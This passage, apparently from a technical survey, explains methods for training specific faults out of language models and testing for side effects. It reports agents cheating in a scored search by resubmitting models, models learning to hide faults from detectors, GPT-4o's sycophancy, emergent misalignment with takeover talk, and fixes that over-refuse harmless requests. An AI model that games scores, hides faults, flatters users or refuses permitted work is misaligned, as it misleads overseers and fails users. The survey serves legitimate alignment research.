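Later methods change the form of the limit or the way training enforces it. Among those described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs as well as their average, and SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also applies the limit to DPO, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

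### Giving more data to the task that lags

When a developer pools several preference datasets, each dataset's size acts as its weight in the loss. A general dataset of 60,000 pairs contributes 100 times as many terms as a set of 600 pairs about one fault. Giving each dataset an equal share corrects this imbalance, but may devote too much training to tasks that the model learns easily.

AutoMixAlign adjusts the balance during training. It first trains a separate specialist on each dataset with DPO and records the specialist's loss on every pair. It then trains one general model and measures how far that model trails each specialist:

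$$e_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i}\ \max\big\{\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i, z),\ 0\big\},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the specialist for dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$. The clipping at zero means that a pair stops contributing once the general model matches the specialist on it. In the reweighting version, each batch has equal numbers of pairs from each task on average, and the algorithm multiplies task $i$'s weight by $e^{e_i}$ before rescaling the weights to sum to one. With equal weights and gaps of 0.3 for chat and 0.1 for coding, the new weights are 55% and 45%. The resampling version uses a similar rule to change how often it draws pairs from each task.

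Corrado and colleagues tested both on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three combinations of chat, coding and safety datasets. Each figure is an average over the relevant tests.

| Training | Chat and coding | Chat and safety | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| DPO on pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| DPO with equal shares | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
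| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

AutoMixAlign had the best average in every combination of tasks. Its reported gain of up to 9.42% is the number of points by which reweighting beat equal shares when all three tasks were combined. The same run beat pooled data by 3.43 points. On chat and safety, equal shares did almost as well as AutoMixAlign. Neither equal shares nor pooling was reliable, since equal shares beat pooling by four points in one combination and lost by six in another.

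Changing the balance explains only part of the gain. Across all three tasks, plain DPO with equal shares scored 44.96. The reweighting version scored 52.61 with equal weights and clipping, 52.61 with changing weights and no clipping, and 54.38 with changing weights and clipping. Either feature alone therefore gave most of the improvement. Without clipping, the model overfitted the coding data, and its score on MBPP, a coding test, fell below its starting value.

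Resampling works better than reweighting when datasets differ greatly in size. In a test with one safety set of 10,000 pairs and ten coding sets of 250, reweighting took only an eleventh of its examples from the safety set, and at most 90% of the model's answers were non-toxic. With resampling, that share quickly approached 100%.

AutoMixAlign takes about as much computation as two ordinary DPO runs, however many tasks there are, which is less than the sweep of four runs above. But it equalizes losses without measuring faults. Matching a specialist's loss doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because the specialist may still have it and because DPO's loss can fall while chosen answers become less probable.

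### Mixing data, merging models or adding a KL term

Developers can also adjust the balance by merging separately trained models. *Merge to Learn* (2024) reports that merging in a new skill worked about as well as retraining on all the data and made training 50–95% more efficient. For developers without test data, it recommends setting the merge weight according to the number of training steps spent on the new skill. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared model averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties preserved earlier skills somewhat better, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

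In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of three data-mixing methods and 12 existing model-merging methods. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best mixing method, Hummer, uses a measure of conflict between datasets. The best existing merging method, TSVM, breaks each model's weight changes into their main directions and reduces the overlap between models. Their own method, RESM, adds steps to limit noise and keep a different number of directions in each layer.

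The table shows the Llama results. The combined gain is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness score is the average of the SaladBench and OR-Bench scores. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety, SaladBench | Avoiding needless refusals, OR-Bench | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
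| Hummer (mixing) | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| TSVM (merging) | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 13.00% |
| RESM (merging) | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |

On Mistral, the combined gains were only 1.53%, 2.45% and 3.36%. By this measure, three of the 12 existing merging methods beat Hummer on each model, but only TSVM beat it on both. The choice of merging method therefore matters at least as much as the choice between merging and mixing.

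The combined gain also implicitly gives more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. Llama started with a very low score on OR-Bench, so improvements there produce large percentages and account for most of the merging methods' lead. Hummer did better on helpfulness and SaladBench. A developer fixing a different fault would learn little from the combined gain about whether to merge.

A developer can protect other behaviour during training by mixing in SFT examples of it, or by adding a KL term that penalises divergence from the original model on the same prompts. Suppose the original model gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the examples contain only the first. SFT keeps pushing that answer's probability towards 1, while the KL term has no effect until the probabilities move, and then pulls them back towards their original values.

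Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects, with only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data was not enough, and a KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off. The model had not written the examples itself, which may have put mixing at a disadvantage.

### Deciding when to stop

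The number of training steps affects the result as much as any weight, and developers use several signals to choose it. Preference accuracy takes the least extra computation, since training already computes the necessary probabilities. It is the share of pairs in which the model favours the chosen answer, but implementations define this differently. FTPO checks whether the chosen token currently scores higher than the rejected one, and developers have stopped training at thresholds from 35% to 95%. DPO software often counts a pair as correct if the margin is positive, which requires only an improvement over the reference model. A pair can therefore count as correct when the faulty answer is still 10 times as probable as the clean one, if it was 20 times as probable under the reference model.

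Another signal is the KL divergence from the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that, with DPO and related methods, performance commonly rises and then falls as the divergence grows. The divergence at which performance peaks differs between runs, so a developer can't rely on a fixed limit.

However, we can estimate how much divergence a fix requires using only samples from the reference model. The best model under a KL penalty is the reference model with each answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO, so we can calculate the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence from those samples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that about 1,000 samples per prompt give a reliable estimate over most of the range.

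Suppose 10% of answers loop, a clean answer has a reward of 1 and a looped one 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. Reweighting multiplies the weight of clean answers by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which lowers the looping rate to 1.5% with a divergence of only 0.06. If a real run reaches 1.5% with a divergence of 5, nearly all of the movement was unnecessary for the fix, and the developer has good reason to look for side effects.

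Counting the fault in newly generated answers is the most direct check but also the slowest, because the model has to write full answers at every checkpoint. Small samples also can't separate one low rate from another. With 500 answers and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and even 300 answers without a fault are compatible with a rate of 1%. One compromise is to track preference accuracy and divergence continuously, count the fault at only a few checkpoints, and apply the same limit on lost skill as in a sweep.

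### Loss functions written by a language model

Developers can also use a language model for parts of this search. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the code and scores of known losses and had it write a new one. A program checked the code, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, measured the result on the chat test MT-Bench, and returned the score to GPT-4 for the next proposal. The researchers evaluated about 100 losses this way.

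The loss they named DiscoPOP mixes DPO's loss with an exponential one. With $m$ for DPO's margin and $\tau = 0.05$, it is

$$\big(1 - \sigma(m/\tau)\big)\ln\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) + \sigma(m/\tau)\,e^{-m}.$$

A search can pick a loss that does well on one test but not on another. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978 compared with 7.888 for DPO, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, a different chat test, with a win rate of 10.7% against 11.2%. DiscoPOP ranked only sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues listed, but it reached 13.2% on AlpacaEval. They singled it out after seeing such results, so these tests are no longer an independent measure of its quality. With a correction for answer length, DiscoPOP scored 14.8%, practically the same as the 14.7% of an existing DPO model trained from the same starting point. It was slightly worse than DPO at summarization.

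The search used only $\beta = 0.05$, and DiscoPOP had trouble converging when $\beta$ was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher, so a loss and its coefficients have to be tested together. The search also scored losses on general chat quality, so it provides no evidence about whether a language model can design a loss for a particular fault.

### An agent that chooses data and settings

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, automates more of the process and targets specific faults. Its agent starts with one example of bad behaviour and hypothesises what kind of prompt provokes it. It then generates 20 prompts that should provoke the fault and 20 similar harmless ones, measures how the model responds, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. Ten rounds produced about 50 to 60 hypotheses per fault. The agent sets aside the prompts from some of the most unusual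 hypotheses for a final test.

It then trains the model with SFT and LoRA on a mixture of these prompts and ordinary instructions, the latter paired with answers the model gave before this training. After each run, the agent reads the results and chooses new values for the learning rate, the LoRA settings, the number of passes, the share of ordinary data and the weight of each hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent limits similar to those in the hypothetical sweep. It had to minimize overcautious responses to harmless prompts while keeping the fault rate below 5% and the loss on capability tests to no more than 1%.

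Tests of the agent covered sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The sycophancy data included users who correctly pointed out a mistake, so the model couldn't succeed by never changing its answer. On the unusual prompts set aside for testing, the trained model was sycophantic in 5.3% of cases, just above the limit, and overcautious in 1.1%.

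On established tests by other researchers, the sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The sycophancy rate was still much higher than 5.3%, so the agent's own prompts covered only part of the fault. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, fell from 52.9% to 52.4%. Each of these figures has a reported uncertainty of 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm that the loss stayed within 1%.

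Zhang and colleagues report that the agent beat random data mixtures on all three faults. The comparison favours the agent because it could try 30 combinations of settings. The random mixtures used five proportions of harmful and harmless prompts, with fixed, hand-tuned settings. Another baseline generated ten times as many prompts as needed and kept the 10% that provoked the worst answers. It left a failure rate of 12.7% on the unusual jailbreak prompts. Neither baseline shows whether the agent chooses settings better than an ordinary automated sweep with the same 30 runs.

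The agent did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost other skills far more easily. To prevent this, it used ordinary instructions for 85% of the training data, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two points. When Zhang and colleagues applied the hand-tuned settings from Qwen to Llama, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%, although the two models are similar in size. For models that lose skills this easily, they recommend mixing the targeted data into the main post-training data instead of adding a separate stage afterwards.

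## Testing whether a fix harmed other behaviour

Most side effects are smaller and less obvious than Llama's collapse on MMLU-Pro, and some affect behaviour the developer never thought to measure. To find them, a developer needs a fair comparison and often far more test questions than published studies use.

### A fair comparison

The developer trains two models from the same checkpoint, one with the targeted objective and a control that gets the same amount of training without it. If the fix is a penalty in GRPO, the control is the same run without the penalty. If the fix is a separate DPO stage, the control gets an equally long DPO stage on ordinary preference pairs.

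A developer needs a control, trained the same way but without the targeted loss, to tell whether that loss or the extra training harmed other behaviour. Suppose accuracy in mathematics is 70% at the starting checkpoint and 67% after the fix. If the control also falls to 67%, the extra training caused the drop, and changing the targeted loss is unlikely to help. If the control stays at 70%, the targeted loss is the likely cause.

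The fixed model and the control each need several training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and, in GRPO, the sampled answers. If scores from runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between one fixed model and one control has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however many questions the test contains. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to 0.6 points.

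The tests should include forms of the fault that were absent from training, and also the opposite fault:

| Fault | Form to keep out of training | Opposite fault |
|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | Structured output, if training used prose | Avoiding repetition that the task requires |
| Invented tool calls | An irrelevant tool, if training offered none | Not calling a tool that is available and needed |
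| Sycophancy | Pressure over several turns | Ignoring a user's valid correction |
| Obeying harmful requests | A new kind of jailbreak | Refusing harmless requests |
| False statements | New topics | Declining questions the model could answer |

Penalizing a detected fault can teach a model to hide it from the detector, so at least one test should use a detector that was not part of training.

The developer should choose the unrelated skills to test before seeing any results. With 20 independent tests and the usual 5% significance threshold, a harmless fix has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Retesting a flagged skill on new questions usually shows whether the fix really harmed it.

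### How many answers a test needs

If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, this is about 3.2 percentage points. Comparing two such models on separate sets of 200 questions would detect a true five-point loss only about one time in five, and a one-point loss hardly more often than chance.

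To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% threshold, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from each model. For a drop from 70% to 69%, that is about 33,000.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better, so the number needed is approximately $7.84\,d/(p_1-p_2)^2$, where $d$ is the fraction of questions that exactly one model gets right. If the two models' successes were independent, $d$ would be 42%, and the test would again need about 33,000 questions. A model and its lightly trained copy agree much more often, and if $d$ is 10%, about 7,800 questions are enough.

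Detecting rare faults also takes large samples. A model with a fault rate of 1% still has a 5% chance of giving 300 clean answers in a row. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean answers in a row. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would still give 1,000 faulty ones.

### Ten faults and an automated search

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used several of these checks at Anthropic. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, one fault at a time.

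For each fault, four agents surveyed published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. Each wrote down its method before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on a stronger model's answers. A monitoring model checked every method's code before it ran.

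The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest form of a fault.

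Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to larger models. The last column shows how many times as many parameters the larger model had.

| Fault | Model in the search | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
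| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

Anthropic gives the size of the larger model as both 4.5, the figure for deception, and 4.7, the largest ratio in the study.

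For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Using a variety of benchmarks in the search seems to have been important for this. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, it closed 70.9% of the gap there, but of two other benchmarks, the gap widened by 11.9% on one and narrowed by only 2.0% on the other.

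The multi-turn audits are a stricter test. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length, at both model sizes. Chen and colleagues did not use these audits to choose the methods, so the audits are more independent evidence than the benchmarks.

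Improvements in three-turn audits varied more than the benchmarks suggested. The winning method against prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The winning method against deception had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but it lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. A middle-ranked deception method did about as well in the audits, so the later progress on the benchmarks may have added little.

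### What the capability limit missed

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general skills, which they measured with 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. They acknowledge that, with tests this small, a method fails only if its score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, an ordinary significance test of the difference between the two scores would detect a drop of about 9 points, even without comparing the two models question by question.

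The winning methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was within the allowed limit, but together they suggest that the methods make models worse at following instructions. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would drop in only about one in a thousand studies. The true probability is higher because some faults share a starting model and all use the same prompts. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points.

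These results don't support the statement in Anthropic's summary that the fixes improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, more cautiously describes capability as "largely" preserved. The limit on capability loss covers only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, so the methods may have harmed other, unmeasured skills.

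### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven faults. The team then implemented each proposal and trained the model with three seeds. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

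The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not. Also, for each fault, the best of roughly 150 scored methods is compared with only a handful of proposals. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points too high.

The choice of averages can make the agents' advantage look even larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, counting only the best method from each of several runs, while six researchers closed an average of 20%, counting every proposal. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human proposal, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%. Chen and colleagues propose that agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than treating the result as a direct contest.

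Noise in the scores also gave the agents a way to cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports as a winner. A developer who reruns a test until a fix passes is also relying on chance, perhaps without noticing.

### Whether the winners changed the loss or the data

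The winning method for deception, unlike the one for sycophancy, kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the data. It used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model learned to correct the first and accept the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. Training examples also included harmless formatting instructions, which the model had to follow.

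The winning method for sycophancy changed the loss. It used self-distillation, in which the teacher is made from the same model as the student. The agents improved the teacher with activation steering, shifting its internal activations away from sycophancy.

Of all the proposals, 56% used SFT and 28% used preference optimization, mainly DPO and its variants. Most proposals for power seeking used preference losses. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched to preference losses partway through because these losses scored better. About 63% of proposals added an anchor, either a KL penalty or examples of ordinary instructions.

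Chen and colleagues tested how much the loss mattered by repeating the sycophancy search with restrictions. The last two columns show the gap closed on two of the benchmarks, one on feedback the model gives users and one on personal disputes.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
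| SFT and self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Data mattered more in the earlier experiments, but here better data couldn't make up for the plain SFT loss. The overall score exaggerates the difference because it is a geometric mean, and SFT barely changed the results on disputes. On feedback, SFT alone achieved more than half of the best improvement. Each row comes from a single search on one small model, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the unseen tests for the restricted searches.

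In another experiment, the agent could change only the data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of around 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it. But the agent had optimized for this audit, and the full training had to cover much more than ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

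Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap for anyone who plans to apply such a fix before the last stage of training, because a long RLVR stage erased the gain in chat quality that Olmo 3 got from DPO.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had passed most of its tests, but the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

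According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably also encouraged flattery directly, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

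Testing two changes separately can miss a failure that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than an honest one on the main reward, and each change raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2 relative to the honest one. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

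The user test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. More flattery could improve both results. OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised evaluations for other problems, which matter because a sycophancy test may not detect them.

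### Safety training that cost reasoning ability

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests affected them. The main model, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary chat model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained it further with SFT, making five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

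| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its 10-point drop on AIME24 is three problems out of 30, so the evidence for that drop is much weaker than the evidence for DirectRefusal's.

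On two other models, the drop in GPQA score depended heavily on the training data. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model by only one point, perhaps because its examples came from a related DeepSeek model, but it also removed few of that model's harmful answers. On the third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers at all.

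*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, and attributes that drop directly to the training. This attribution needs a control, because five passes over 1,000 harmless examples with short, fixed reasoning might also have taught the model to stop thinking at length. The drop would then be due to the format rather than the refusals. Huang and colleagues did not train a model on such harmless examples for comparison, and their safety stage included no reasoning examples to preserve the earlier skill.

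The experiment therefore shows that safety training can badly harm other behaviour, but not that this harm is unavoidable. Proposed remedies fall into the same two groups as the winning methods in the Anthropic study. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers build better safety examples with reasoning, while the RPSA method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

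### Narrow training that changed unrelated behaviour

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Its responses then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world, although the training data contained only code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen after the fact because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the figure was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and two seeds. As a control, they trained a model on secure code for each one trained on insecure code, and compared the two.

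The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the study's test. Among 12 open models, only two showed a significant effect with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with just one seed. A study with a single run could have reached either conclusion about Llama-3.1-70B, because the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse on a 10-point scale with the first seed, which was not significant, and a significant 2.06 points worse with the second.

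Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the control had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping early is an easy precaution, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that no harm had occurred. They used the same test to choose the checkpoints and to judge them, so the result needs checking on new prompts.

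These experiments used deliberately bad training examples, whereas a targeted objective is meant to teach good behaviour. They show that a narrow change can spread to other behaviour, but not how often a well-designed fix does. OpenAI's goblin case is closer to such a fix, since the reward was only meant to encourage a playful style.

Such tests can be less precise than their number of answers suggests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 prompts. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,344 answers would give only as much precision as about 300 independent ones.

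A single rate of bad answers can also hide which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures several behaviours separately and finds that deception increased fairly consistently across models, while other changes varied. All the models also became less coherent, and some lost other abilities. A developer who suspects that a fix has affected other behaviour should count each kind of bad answer separately and also check coherence. The study used only one seed per combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

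### Fixes that interfere with each other

Two fixes that work separately can also fail when combined. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that reducing false statements can weaken refusals. It traces this to attention heads, the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens. Some heads carry information about both behaviours, so suppressing them to fix one affects the other.

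A fix can also introduce new errors within the fault it targets. *Beacon* (2025) tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions in the prompt, without any training. It reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was told to disregard emotional framing, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. Most of the remaining errors still involved emotional framing, but almost a third were of a new kind, related to tone.

To measure how two fixes interact, a developer needs four models: one with neither fix, two with one fix each, and one with both. Suppose the model with neither fix is sycophantic in 30% of answers. A sycophancy fix alone lowers the rate to 10%, a fix for false statements alone lowers it to 28%, and both together lower it to 20%. The sycophancy fix lowers the rate by 20 points alone but by only 8 when the other fix is present, so the interaction reduces its effect by 12 points. Estimating the interaction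 takes about twice as many answers per model as estimating a difference between two models with the same precision, because it combines the random errors of four measurements instead of two.

If the developer applies the fixes one after the other, the order can matter too. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested this with 417 combinations of changes to a model. The changes were knowledge editing, which updates facts; unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge; and compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. They applied each pair in both orders and measured

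$$\big|\kappa(\text{A then B}) - \kappa(\text{B then A})\big|,$$

where $\kappa$ is the success of one of the two changes. Zero means that the order makes no difference to it.

The order of the changes often mattered a great deal, but no order was best in every case. Editing facts before compressing the model worked better with the compression method GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. MMLU scores didn't reliably show whether both changes still worked, so a developer has to measure each fix again after adding the next. The study didn't test preference losses or targeted rewards, and its results may not apply to them.

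The Anthropic study has more direct evidence on training against several faults at once. In two week-long searches, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents look for methods that reduced ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 scored attempts reduced all ten faults, so the goals were broadly compatible. The fault that most often got worse was helping with harmful projects, which increased in 135 attempts.

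The larger conflict was with helpfulness. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 on a scale that combines the number of faults improved with the size of the gaps closed. Another method scored 48.0 and closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 16.7% for the accepted one, but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between the two was rejected for the same reason. On the 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 methods that beat the best accepted score refused too many harmless requests, and the top four also lost accuracy in school mathematics. If Chen and colleagues had measured only the ten faults, they would have picked one of the rejected methods.
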